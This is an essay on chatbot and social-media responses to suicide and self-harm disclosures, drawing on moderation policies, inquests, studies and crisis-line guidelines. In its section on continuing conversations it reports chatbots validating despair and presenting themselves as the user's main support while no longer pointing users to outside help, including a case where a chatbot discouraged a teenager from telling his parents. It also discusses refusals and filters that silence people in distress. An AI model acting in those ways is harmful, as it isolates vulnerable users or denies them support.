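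This suggests that a block could also silence people without shaming them. A notice that a message has violated a policy may look like the beginning of the consequences they fear, especially if they don't know who can read the message. A kinder tone would not fix that. The notice would also have to explain truthfully what the flag means and whether anyone will be told.

A refusal from a chatbot may hurt less than one from a person. One adolescent in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* found a chatbot easier to open up to because it isn't human, and someone who expects no feelings from it may dismiss its refusal as a software fault. But the refusal may hurt more if the person chose a chatbot because they expected it not to judge them. Li's and Dayo's accounts fit the second possibility, but a few interviews can't establish which reaction is more common.

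### How continuing the conversation can do harm

Even if refusals do all the harm that Ni and Yang suspect, a chatbot that keeps talking isn't necessarily safer. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, suppressing refusals usually made the replies riskier. An uninterrupted conversation could make things worse in at least three ways.

Users can grow more dependent on a chatbot. Qiao, another of Song and colleagues' participants, believed that her chatbot loved her, and she was afraid of losing it. Firuza worried that she would start using ChatGPT too much, and made herself spend as much time with friends as she had spent with it. Ajmani and colleagues list repeated crisis disclosures and sustained avoidance of other people as possible signs of over-reliance. These signs could also mean that the person has no one else, so developers would need to be careful about treating them as a reason to withdraw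 support.

A chatbot can validate despair. One of Siddals and colleagues' participants complained that his chatbot would "relentlessly support you and take your side", and several of Song and colleagues' participants feared that constant positivity could affirm harmful behaviour without the user noticing. This is tolerable when someone wants support over an argument with a friend, but dangerous when they believe that everyone would be better off without them. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal patients and overrated those that sounded warm or validating, including some that suicide experts considered clinically inappropriate. A model that judges its own replies in the same way would rate some inappropriate replies as good because they sound comforting.

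A chatbot can also take the place of other people. Zuromski and colleagues warn that someone who finds a chatbot helpful may put off getting other help, and they cite the death of a 16-year-old whom a chatbot had discouraged from telling his parents. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. Those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to tell friends, after adjustment for their general willingness to seek help, but more inclined to tell an intimate partner. The study was small and measured intentions at one time, so it can't show that chatbots displace friends. People who find it hard to tell their friends might be more interested in chatbots.

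Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots with a scripted user who declined outside help. The chatbots that stopped recommending it soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, a strong correlation (−0.80). In one conversation, the user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, and it replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but stopped mentioning anyone else who could help. Programmes that train ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal teach them to connect the person with care, not to become the person's main support.

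These risks are the best argument for interrupting. If the chatbot has become a substitute for other people, stopping the conversation might push someone towards a friend or a helpline. That depends on who else they have and whether they are willing to talk to them. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, most of 1,805 American adults said they would turn first to family or friends with a mental health concern, but 13% said they would turn to no one. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people call when a search engine displays a crisis line, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. An interruption is therefore least likely to work for some of the people in most danger.

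When people say a chatbot conversation helped them reach another person, it mostly helped by continuing. JeeP, a 60-year-old in Siddals and colleagues' study, said that talking to a chatbot had made him more comfortable about starting therapy. Another participant's chatbot encouraged her to talk to her therapist when things got too dark. These are anecdotes from satisfied users, but there aren't even anecdotes like these to support interrupting the conversation. On present evidence, a chatbot should keep talking while helping the person reach someone else, much more urgently if the person has decided to act tonight.

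### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, by Thanksgiving, depressed. They did not know she was suicidal, nor did her best friend or therapist. Months later, the friend found a record, nearly 1,800 pages long, of Rottenberg's conversations with Harry, a ChatGPT persona she had used as a therapist.

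ChatGPT had recommended 988, the US crisis line, to Laura Reiley's daughter, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Nobody can know whether that is true, or whether her daughter would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently.

Still, a refusal probably would not have been a reliable answer. She was telling ChatGPT what she told no one else. A refusal might have led her to speak to her therapist, but it might equally have stopped her from telling anyone. But the conversation continued for months without her suicidal thoughts reaching anyone who could assess the danger. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to someone trained in assessing suicide risk, and that chatbots don't make that connection.

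Rottenberg already had a therapist, and she was close to her parents and a friend. Advice to "talk to a professional" would have sent her back to the therapist she was already seeing but not confiding in. It would have been more useful to ask what made confiding in the therapist hard, but chatbots rarely ask this. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help asked what was getting in the way.

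## What social media moderation shows about removing self-harm posts

Social media companies had to decide how to handle disclosures of suicidal thoughts long before people started making them to chatbots. Most platforms now leave up posts in which people describe their own suffering, and remove posts that encourage suicide or self-harm or give instructions for it. Their choice is harder in one respect than a chatbot company's, because a post that helps its author can harm the people who read it.

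### What the platforms remove and what they leave up

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes some of the most detailed rules on self-harm posts. According to its *Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders*, the company removes content that promotes, encourages or coordinates suicide or self-injury or gives instructions for it, and content that mocks victims and survivors. It leaves up a person's written or spoken admission that they are suicidal or harm themselves, but offers crisis resources and shows the post only to adults. It treats vague statements that might be suicidal, including memes that present death as an escape, the same way.

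If the five messages were public posts, Meta would probably leave up Message A, from the person who wishes not to wake up, and remove Message D, from someone who wants to push a classmate towards self-harm. The outcome for Message C is less clear because the rules ban giving instructions but don't mention asking for them.

The adults-only restriction hides a teenager's post from friends of the same age, who may be most likely to notice that something is wrong. Under its livestream rule, which follows expert advice, Meta leaves a stream up for as long as possible when someone says they intend to attempt suicide, because a friend or relative who is watching might call emergency services. Meta stops the stream if the threat turns into an attempt, to protect viewers.

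In its 2025 safety report to Singapore's media regulator, TikTok says it allows information about warning signs and professional help, as well as stories about overcoming suicidal urges that don't mention a method. It doesn't allow people to share plans for suicide or self-harm, so posting Message B, which announces a decision to act tonight, would break its rules. The post could also lead TikTok to contact emergency services, which it may do when a threat to life is specific, credible and imminent. Message A fits neither the allowed nor the banned categories, because its sender has no plan and hasn't overcome suicidal urges.

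That rule may have changed. In March 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, recorded a shorter version. It bans showing, promoting or giving instructions for suicide and self-harm but doesn't mention plans. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) reported that TikTok would replace its guidelines again on 24 September.

Other platforms make a similar distinction. X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* (2026) allows posts that seek support or discuss recovery but prohibits posts that encourage or depict self-harm. YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* supports creators who talk about their own experiences.

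Reddit relies more on its users. Anyone worried by a post can report that its author is considering suicide or serious self-harm. Reddit then contacts the author confidentially and offers to connect them with Crisis Text Line, according to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Support on Social Media*. The Next Web's *Reddit partners with an SMS hotline to help users expressing suicidal thoughts* (2020) covered the tool's launch in March 2020. A report is a request to help the author, and the post can stay up. Unlike a classifier, the tool depends on users reporting in good faith, and some have reported people they were arguing with so that Reddit would send them the message as an insult.

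Krishnan and colleagues and Goel and colleagues could use real disclosures from r/SuicideWatch in their experiments because Reddit leaves such posts up.

A platform can remove a post and still help its author. In *Tightening Our Policies and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm* (2019), Facebook promised to keep sending resources to people who post content promoting self-harm, even when it takes the content down. According to TalkLife's *What should I do if I think someone is at risk*, moderators at the peer-support app may contact the author of a flagged post and sometimes also remove it. Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, gives two reasons to report a post: the author may get support, and other users stay safe. Azure OpenAI's default filter acts only on the content, so any help for the person depends on what the developer has added.

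### Instagram's ban on graphic images

Until 2019, Instagram allowed people to post some graphic images to disclose their own self-harm. In January that year, the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who had died in 2017, said publicly that he believed Instagram had helped to kill her. The next month, Instagram announced that it would stop allowing graphic self-harm images, even for disclosure. Axios' *Facebook tightens rules around self-harm images* (2019) reported further limits on Facebook and Instagram in September. Meta's *Working with experts around the world to support our global community* attributes the policy to its regular consultations with suicide prevention experts.

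Under its current rule, Meta removes graphic self-injury content "regardless of context". It therefore removes such a picture even when the person posted it to ask for help, because the picture could harm other people. Meta allows non-graphic images of healed injuries behind a warning screen, for adults only.

Instagram's 2019 change is a poor precedent for blocking disclosures to a chatbot, because the company removed one kind of image but still let people write that they were suicidal. It said at the time that it didn't want to stigmatise or isolate people in distress.

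### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

The 2022 inquest into Molly Russell's death heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, including about 2,100 on suicide, self-harm or depression. Andrew Walker, the senior coroner, declined to record her death as suicide. Good Law Project reported his conclusion that she had harmed herself while experiencing depression and "the negative effects of online content". CYP Now's *Molly Russell* quotes his finding that the content contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

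Walker said that algorithms had selected some of the material without Molly asking for it, and that she had viewed it in binges. Some of it portrayed self-harm and suicide as the inevitable result of a condition from which nobody recovers. Some discouraged talking to people who might have helped.

STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that the site was not safe when Molly used it, while Elizabeth Lagone of Meta said she believed that posts the family thought encouraged suicide were safe. Lagone defended the posts partly by arguing that people should be able to express themselves. Walker was concerned with their effect on a reader, and Children's Commissioner for England Rachel de Souza quoted his conclusion that the material "shouldn't have been available for a child to see". Lagone and Walker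 could both be right about the same post if it relieved the person who wrote it and harmed a 14-year-old who saw hundreds like it.

The coroner sent his report on preventing future deaths to the British government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022). His recommendations included considering an independent regulator and new laws to protect children, according to *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), published by Leigh Day, the family's solicitors.

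Walker had unusually detailed evidence about what Molly saw, and his finding that it contributed to her death is worth taking seriously. But an inquest examines a single death, so it can't show how many other young people see the same posts without harm or find them comforting.

### How strong the evidence on exposure is

Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. In the first survey, 43% said they had seen self-harm content on Instagram, most of them by accident. Those who had seen it were more likely to report self-harm and signs of suicidality a month later. The link between exposure and these problems remained after the researchers accounted for similar content from other sources.

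Measuring exposure first makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the results only reflect distressed people looking for self-harm content. Someone whose mental health is getting worse may linger on such posts, get more of them from the algorithm and then harm themselves for reasons that already existed. Researchers can't ethically settle the question by showing self-harm images to vulnerable people, so the evidence will probably remain observational.

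Amnesty International and two research groups tested what TikTok recommends by running automated accounts that showed an interest in mental health. After five to six hours, almost half the videos these accounts received were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as accounts without that interest received. Researchers also ran accounts by hand, posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States and rewatching the mental health videos TikTok suggested. Within 3 to 20 minutes, more than half of the feed was about mental health struggles.

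The accounts did not belong to real teenagers, so the experiment shows what a teenager might see, not how it would affect them. Amnesty also relied on its own judgement that the videos were potentially harmful. Still, the experiment supports Walker's description of algorithms feeding a vulnerable user more of the same. TikTok accepts that such repetition can be a problem. In its report to Singapore, it says it tries not to recommend clusters of videos on topics such as sadness, even though each video may be harmless on its own.

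If the harm comes from seeing hundreds of sad posts in a row, a company could reduce it by changing what its algorithm recommends, without deleting the posts.

### What happens when platforms remove posts

People often find a way around a ban. In 2012, Instagram restricted some tags associated with eating disorders, hiding some from search and putting warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had replaced the restricted tags with misspellings, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the misspelled tags drew 15% to 30% more participation than posts with the originals, and their content was more toxic and more often about self-harm.

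The study can't establish that the restrictions made the community worse, because it had no comparison group of users who weren't subject to them. The people who invented new spellings may have been the most committed from the start. The restrictions might also have kept newcomers from finding the posts, a benefit that an analysis of the remaining posts couldn't detect. The study does show that a filter based on known words stops working on the people who have the most reason to avoid it.

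For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) spent two years observing people with eating disorders online and interviewing them to learn how removing posts affects the people who posted them. Participants felt pressure to present a version of their illness that platforms and other users would tolerate, and some found ways to resist. Because recovery stories are easily accepted, people who are still ill may learn to imitate them or stay quiet. TikTok's policy of allowing stories about overcoming urges could have the same effect on people who haven't overcome theirs.

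In *#Online harms or benefits?*, Lavis and Winter (2020) observed discussions of self-harm on Twitter, Reddit and Instagram and interviewed ten people about them. Peer support was central to these discussions. People generally came to the material because they already harmed themselves and wanted to be understood or to get help. Lavis and Winter acknowledge that support from others who self-harm can also help keep the self-harm going, but they warn that removing posts indiscriminately could take away support from people who have little elsewhere.

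Ten interviews and a sample of online discussions can't show how often peer support helps, and people who were hurt by what they saw may have left and so be missing from the study. But the finding is compatible with Arendt and colleagues' survey, whose participants had mostly come across the content by accident. Lavis and Winter's participants had mostly gone looking for it, and the same post could affect the two groups differently.

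The studies by Chancellor and colleagues and by Feuston and colleagues are both about eating disorders. People disclosing suicidal thoughts probably also fear losing a post or an audience, but they may not have the same kind of community or the same interest in keeping it hidden. None of these studies tracked whether people harmed themselves more or less after a removal.

### How Facebook searched for people at risk

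Facebook has also used classifiers to find people who might need help. It began testing AI for this in the United States in 2017 and later that year extended it to most countries outside the European Union, where privacy rules are stricter. Before that, it depended on users to report worrying posts.

Facebook's software scored the words of a post and the comments on it. Friends' comments, such as "Are you ok?" and "Can I help?", were strong signals of risk. Facebook also used AI to rank reports so that trained reviewers would see the most urgent ones first, which is a sensible use for a flag that is often wrong. A reviewer could then send the author crisis resources or, if the danger seemed immediate, contact emergency services near the author.

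In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people worldwide in the past year. Facebook did not publish how many of those people were in danger, how many got care after the visit, how many were harmed because police came, or how many people at risk its software missed.

Barnett and Torous (2019), writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, criticised this lack of transparency and asked whether Facebook's programme amounted to medical research, which would normally require ethical review and participants' consent. Users had not asked for the screening and could not opt out. Facebook could argue that someone about to attempt suicide is in no position to give consent. That would be a good reason to act without consent in an emergency, but not to withhold the results from outside researchers.

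A small published evaluation, such as Glasner and colleagues' follow-up of Sona's alerts, can be more informative than a large count of interventions because it lets outsiders begin to judge whether an alert justifies a phone call or a police visit. This matters for chatbots too, because their alerts can now prompt police checks.

In 2021, Facebook added a note to *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (Davis, 2019), a post by its global head of safety. According to the updated post, the algorithms help to identify potential suicide and self-injury content and are not intended to diagnose anyone. Meta's current rules still provide for contacting local emergency services when its staff are concerned about immediate harm.

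### Danger to readers and danger to the author

Facebook's detection system estimated how much danger the person writing a post was in, whereas content rules require judging how much danger the post poses to its readers. Park, Baik and colleagues, in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, built a set of test cases for judging the danger to readers. They point out that earlier research on detecting suicide content had mostly concerned the danger to the writer.

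They collected 43,244 posts in Korean from Twitter, a question-and-answer site, support forums and an online community. Language models made a preliminary selection, partly to spare the human annotators from reading thousands of distressing posts. Two medical experts then graded each selected post independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. The final set of 452 posts has five grades:

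- **Illegal**: could actively encourage or assist suicide, which South Korean law prohibits.
- **Harmful**: legal, but clearly likely to cause suicide or self-harm among the general public.
- **Potentially harmful**: might trigger some readers and leave others unaffected, or even help them.
- **Harmless**: neutral information about suicide, or content that helps to prevent it.
- **Non-suicide**: unrelated to suicide.

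After the second round of annotation, the annotators' agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that experts can apply these grades fairly consistently. GPT-4, now an old model, reached an F1 of 0.66 for illegal content and 0.77 for harmful content. The tests used machine translations into English, which sometimes got suicide-related slang wrong.

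Experts graded 163 posts, more than a third of the set, as "potentially harmful", meaning they thought the effect would depend on who was reading. This was the largest group, but the team had deliberately balanced the selection, so the count doesn't show how common such posts are online.

*Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, includes examples that show how much the two kinds of danger can differ. In one tweet, the writer wishes to escape self-harm and seems to want help, but the experts graded it harmful because of the graphic image attached. In another, the writer lists ways they imagine dying, and the experts graded it illegal because it names methods.

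In the moderation system that Park and colleagues propose, moderators would report illegal posts to the platform and to the police, so that the person who wrote them could face legal sanctions. They would ask the platform to delete harmful posts, decide case by case about potentially harmful ones, and leave harmless ones unreviewed. None of these actions is meant to help the person who wrote the post. The police could treat someone who listed ways of dying as a suspect, and moderators might never notice someone whose despair endangered nobody else.

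The table shows how the five messages might be graded if their senders had posted them publicly. It uses the Korean grades for danger to readers and Krishnan and colleagues' levels for danger to the author. All the entries are inferences from the published definitions.

| Message | Danger to readers | Danger to the author |
|---|---|---|
| A: wishes not to wake up | Potentially harmful or harmless | Ideation |
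| B: has decided to act tonight | Potentially harmful | Attempt, the highest level |
| C: in despair, asks how | Potentially harmful | Behavior |
| D: wants messages to push a classmate to self-harm | Harmful or illegal | Indicator, the lowest level |
| E: parent asks how to talk to a child who self-harms | Harmless | Indicator |

Messages D and E show the same level of danger to the author, but D is near the top of the scale for danger to readers and E is near the bottom. Message B comes from the person in most danger but gets only a middling grade for danger to readers. A company can't calculate either column from the other, so even an accurate classifier trained to find dangerous content will do badly at finding people in danger. Azure's severity grades have this limitation.

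### How a private chat differs from a public post

The main reason to remove a self-harm post is that strangers may read it. Normally, the only person likely to see a message to a chatbot is the one who wrote it, who already knows what's in it. The studies of exposure and the Molly Russell inquest therefore give no reason to block a disclosure before it reaches the model.

They do give a reason to check the model's replies. In a private chat, the person at risk reads what the chatbot writes. A chatbot that described self-harm graphically, presented suicide as inevitable or discouraged someone from confiding in their family would be supplying the kind of material that Walker found had contributed to Molly's death. Repetition probably has a similar effect in a chat. A hundred replies that each agree a little with someone's hopelessness could do harm even if each one looked harmless on its own.

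The evidence about evasion partly applies to chatbots. Chatbot users have no community in which a new spelling can spread, but they can still learn privately what to avoid. A.D. did so after a flag, and the Ash user did so with a code of shapes and colours.

The findings on peer support are harder to apply to chatbots, because Lavis and Winter's participants valued hearing from people who had been through the same thing, which a chatbot can't offer. But someone whose post is deleted may already have received a reply, and can often write to the same people elsewhere. When a filter blocks a disclosure to a chatbot, nobody has replied and nobody else knows that the person wrote it. So a block could well be worse than a deletion, though no study has compared them.

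The platforms' practice of deciding separately about a post and its author applies fully to chatbots. Facebook could take down a post and still send its author a list of helplines. A chatbot can withhold the method that the sender of Message C asks for and keep talking to them about their despair. Its task is easier than Facebook's because it can do both in the same reply.

A chatbot company can't easily copy Facebook's detection system. Part of that system's accuracy came from comments by friends who had read the post, and a private chat has no comments. Meta's reason for leaving a suicidal person's livestream running doesn't apply either, because it depends on a viewer who might call for help. Keeping someone talking to a chatbot may give others more time to help, but only if the chatbot persuades the person to contact someone or the company alerts someone.

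## What crisis guidelines say a good response contains

Clinicians and crisis lines follow roughly the same steps when someone says they want to die. They acknowledge what the person said, ask directly about suicide, find out how soon the person might act, help them get away from anything dangerous, involve someone else, and check on them afterwards. The evidence is better for some steps than for others, and a chatbot can't carry out all of them.

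### The Columbia scale's six questions

The primary care version of the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* has six questions. Everyone is asked the first two, and a person who answers no to the second skips to the sixth. The table includes the response protocol printed with the questions, under which the clinic's response depends on the last question the person answered yes to.

| Question asks about | Response to a yes |
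|---|---|
| 1. Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Referral to mental health care |
| 2. Actual thoughts of killing oneself | Referral to mental health care |
| 3. Thinking about how | Consultation with a psychiatric nurse or social worker; consider safety precautions |
| 4. Having some intention of acting | Consultation and safety precautions |
| 5. Having worked out details and intending to go ahead | Consultation and safety precautions |
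| 6. Ever having done or prepared anything to end one's life | Consultation, with safety precautions if this was in the past three months |

Question 1 describes Message A almost word for word. The sender of Message C, who asks how to do it, would answer yes to question 3. The sender of Message B intends to act and has chosen a time, so they would probably answer yes to question 5. The scale therefore separates three messages that a self-harm flag can treat the same, and even the mildest leads to an offer of care.

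Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* recommends plain, direct wording and holds that people need no mental health training to ask the scale's questions. The project also credits the scale with helping to prevent suicide, a claim that needs some caution because the project promotes the scale. A screening question can prevent a death only if somebody acts on the answer, and each organisation sets its own thresholds for action. A chatbot company could easily copy the six questions, but it has no nurse or social worker nearby to respond.

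### How a crisis line counsellor starts

Counsellors at 988 Lifeline, the US crisis line, must ask about suicide in every conversation, under 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024). The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. Counsellors can use their own words, but they have to find out two things:

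- whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today
- whether the person has done anything to harm themselves today.

The first question covers several days because someone who isn't ready to talk about today may be able to talk about earlier in the week. The second establishes whether it is safe to keep talking, since a person who has already acted may need an ambulance first.

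Acknowledging the person's distress also has a practical purpose. The 988 Lifeline calls this part of the work active engagement, which means building enough of an alliance that the person will say what is going on and help keep themselves safe. Counsellors who skip it are likely to get worse answers to their other questions.

If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor asks about their desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers", meaning whatever is holding them back. Risk is imminent when staff believe the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. Desire, intent and capability together can be enough to judge the risk imminent. Message B states an intent and a time but doesn't mention capability, so a counsellor would still need to ask about that quickly.

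988 Lifeline (2024) expects counsellors to contact emergency services only if the danger is imminent or already under way and they can't agree a less invasive plan with the person. Counsellors should send help without consent only as a last resort, when the person can't or won't act to secure their own safety or has already begun an attempt.

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that this still permits too much, and calls for an end to interventions without consent. Fear of such interventions keeps some people silent. *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England's 2025 guidance for mental health practitioners, asks them to explain the limits of confidentiality early.

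### Whether asking about suicide makes it more likely

NHS England advises that a direct question about suicide doesn't put the idea into someone's head, despite a common worry that it could, and that people are often relieved to learn they can talk about it. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites research in clinical settings which found that asking doesn't induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. It also cites a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of prevention research, in which treatments that dealt explicitly with suicide did consistently better than those that avoided the subject.

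That is a good reason for a chatbot not to avoid the word. But a chatbot's question may not have the same effect as a clinician's, because patients in those settings had a person in front of them who could act on the answer. The meta-analysis also compared whole treatments, so the benefit can't be attributed to the question alone.

NHS England advises against asking "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which invites a no. It also advises against "Can you keep yourself safe?", because the answer gives the practitioner little information and the question puts the responsibility on the person in distress. The clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested has the chatbot ask whether the person is safe, which is close to the same mistake. It seems better to me to ask whether the person has already done anything to hurt themselves than to ask for a general assurance, since the answer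 determines what should happen next.

Direct questions also have to be part of a wider conversation. NHS England asks practitioners not to take a denial at face value. A chatbot would fall short of that guidance if it asked someone the first two Columbia questions, got two noes and went back to small talk.

### Safety plans and follow-up

Once the immediate danger has eased, the usual next step is a safety plan. NHS England sets out a version by Stanley and Brown, who developed the method, in six steps:

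1. **Warning signs.** The person lists the thoughts, moods or situations that tend to come before a crisis, so that they can act early.
2. **Coping strategies.** They write down things they can do alone that have helped before.
3. **Distraction through connection.** They choose people to see or places to go that take their mind off the distress, without having to explain it.
4. **Support from others.** They name people they can ask for help, and a fallback if those people aren't available.
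5. **Professional support.** They add contact details for clinicians and crisis lines, and note what they would need from them.
6. **A safer environment.** They make it harder to reach anything they might use to harm themselves.

The first five steps run from what a person can manage alone to what needs a professional. The sixth, putting distance between the person and the means of suicide, can't be left until last in an emergency, because that distance gives an impulse time to pass. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can shift within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan or intention to do so even minutes earlier.

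The person and the practitioner write the safety plan together. These plans have largely replaced the no-suicide contract, in which a patient promised not to attempt suicide. According to *Safety Planning*, there is no evidence that these contracts work, and patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. A chatbot that writes "promise me you won't do anything tonight" is asking for such a contract.

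The evidence for safety plans is fairly good in adults. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports 43% fewer suicide attempts and deaths combined among people who made a plan (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). The true reduction could plausibly be from 20% to 59%. In a trial across eight emergency departments, increasing both screening and safety planning cut suicides and suicide-related healthcare visits by 43%, but the design can't separate the effect of the plans from that of the screening.

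The best-known study, by Stanley and Brown's team in 2018, combined a safety plan with follow-up phone calls for US veterans. Patients were about half as likely to show suicidal behaviour over the next six months, and more than twice as likely to engage with mental health care. *Safety Planning for Youth* calls the study a randomised trial, but *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals* describes it as a cohort comparison, in which case differences between the groups could explain part of the effect.

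The phone calls may account for another part. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, found that safety planning seemed to work better as part of wider care than alone. The review behind *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* also identified follow-up contact as a component of effective brief interventions, along with therapeutic engagement, information and safety planning. A chatbot that helps someone write a plan and then ends the conversation therefore offers only part of what researchers tested.

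Evidence for young people is thinner. In one trial of a crisis intervention that involved families and included a safety plan, 92% of young patients received follow-up care, compared with 76% under usual care. This difference is in attendance, not suicide attempts. Young people who were less confident that they could use the plan, for instance by calling a crisis line, later made more attempts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests asking whether someone feels able to call a crisis line as well as giving them the number.

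*Self-harm* (2022), a clinical guideline for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends aftercare within 48 hours of assessment if there are continuing concerns about someone's safety after self-harm. NICE chose this timing because people are most likely to harm themselves again within two or three days. Phone contact within 48 hours of discharge made patients more likely to engage with services. The evidence that earlier contact prevents suicide attempts is weaker, since the studies took place in different settings.

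### Why NICE advises against risk scores

NICE tells staff not to use risk scales, or labels of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also tells them not to use these tools to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It says the assessment should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

NHS England extended this advice to all mental health practitioners. It points out that, of the people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, four in five had been assessed as low or no risk at their last contact. It calls this the "low-risk paradox" and treats it as evidence that the tools don't work.

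The paradox is weaker evidence than it looks. In an invented example, a service rates 500 of its 10,000 patients as high risk, and 1% of them die by suicide, compared with 0.2% of the other 9,500. That makes five deaths in the high-risk group and 19 in the rest, so 79% of the people who died had not been rated high risk, even though patients with that rating were five times as likely to die by suicide.

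By the same numbers, the score is still a terrible way to ration care. A service that treated only the high-risk group would miss 19 of the 24 people who died, and 495 of the 500 people it treated would have survived anyway. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) puts the positive predictive value (precision) of suicide risk tools below 5%, which means that more than 95% of their *high-risk* predictions are wrong. The letter concludes that the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time, but precision doesn't count the patients they rate as low-risk. The invented tool above would have a precision of 1% and still correctly classify about 95% of all patients, because so few of them die.

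NICE's own evidence is limited. Its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included two British cohort studies. Both compared risk assessments by different kinds of staff, and neither compared using a risk tool with not using one. The committee relied mostly on its members' experience, including their experience of services that withheld treatment from people who weren't rated high risk. The review question covered machine-learning tools, but the committee chose not to recommend more research on them.

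In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object that such firm advice needs stronger evidence. They argue that NICE overlooked a large body of research on how well the tools predict, and that nobody knows whether services deny care more often with the tools than without them. Fazel helped develop some of these tools, but the criticism of the evidence review is fair.

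That doesn't justify using the scores, though. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* describes research on patients who had self-harmed, in which most scales did no better than the clinicians' or patients' own ratings and some did considerably worse. Seyedsalehi and Fazel themselves oppose using tools that nobody has properly validated and tested in practice.

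### Severity labels without prediction

All this doesn't necessarily count against Krishnan and colleagues' proposal that moderation systems replace the yes-or-no flag with four levels of severity. Their levels describe what a person has expressed now and how intensive a response that calls for. They didn't check what later happened to the people who wrote the posts, so their test provides no basis for predicting what will happen to someone.

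NICE's objection still applies if a company uses the risk levels to decide who gets less help. The Columbia protocol for primary care mostly avoids this problem, because every yes leads to at least a referral and a yes to a more serious question only adds urgency. A chatbot could follow the same rule. It could put the emergency number at the top of its reply when the level is high, but it should never skip the direct question about suicide or leave out human help because the level is low.

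NHS England asks practitioners to tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today", instead of using risk labels. A system could give a human reviewer a similar note on Message B, such as "says they have decided to act tonight; has not said whether they have already done anything", which would be more useful than "self-harm: high".

### What a chatbot can copy

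NHS England asks practitioners to notice body language and eye contact, which a chatbot can't see. Counsellors on text lines can't see them either, and 988 Lifeline trains people to work without them, so this limitation matters less than it would in a clinic. The larger difference is that counsellors have supervisors and follow-up procedures, which a chatbot lacks unless its company builds them. A supervisor is available whenever the crisis centre is open. If the centre asks for emergency services, staff must check that those services reached the person, and a supervisor then reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

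A general chatbot also shouldn't copy 988 Lifeline's rule of asking everyone about suicide. The Lifeline asks because the person has contacted a suicide prevention service, which someone who wants help with a spreadsheet hasn't done. A chatbot should ask when something in the conversation gives it a reason to.

The human role closest to a chatbot's may be a teacher's. NICE separately advises staff outside health and social care, when someone who has self-harmed comes to them, to treat the person with respect and compassion, deal with urgent physical needs, find out whether there is immediate concern about their safety, get advice from a health professional, and make sure they know where to find support. A chatbot can do most of this in text, but it can't consult a colleague. NICE had no research evidence for this advice and relied on its committee's experience.

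NICE also advises against punitive approaches to people who frequently self-harm, because its committee believed these approaches increase distress and could lead to more self-harm or suicide. The committee had measures such as prosecution in mind, but the same reasoning applies to suspending someone's account over a disclosure.

For Message E, from the parent of a child who self-harms, NICE lists what families need to know. This includes how to support the child, recognise signs that they may self-harm, respond if the child self-harms again, and cope with the family's own strain. A response can cover all of this without a clinician in the conversation.

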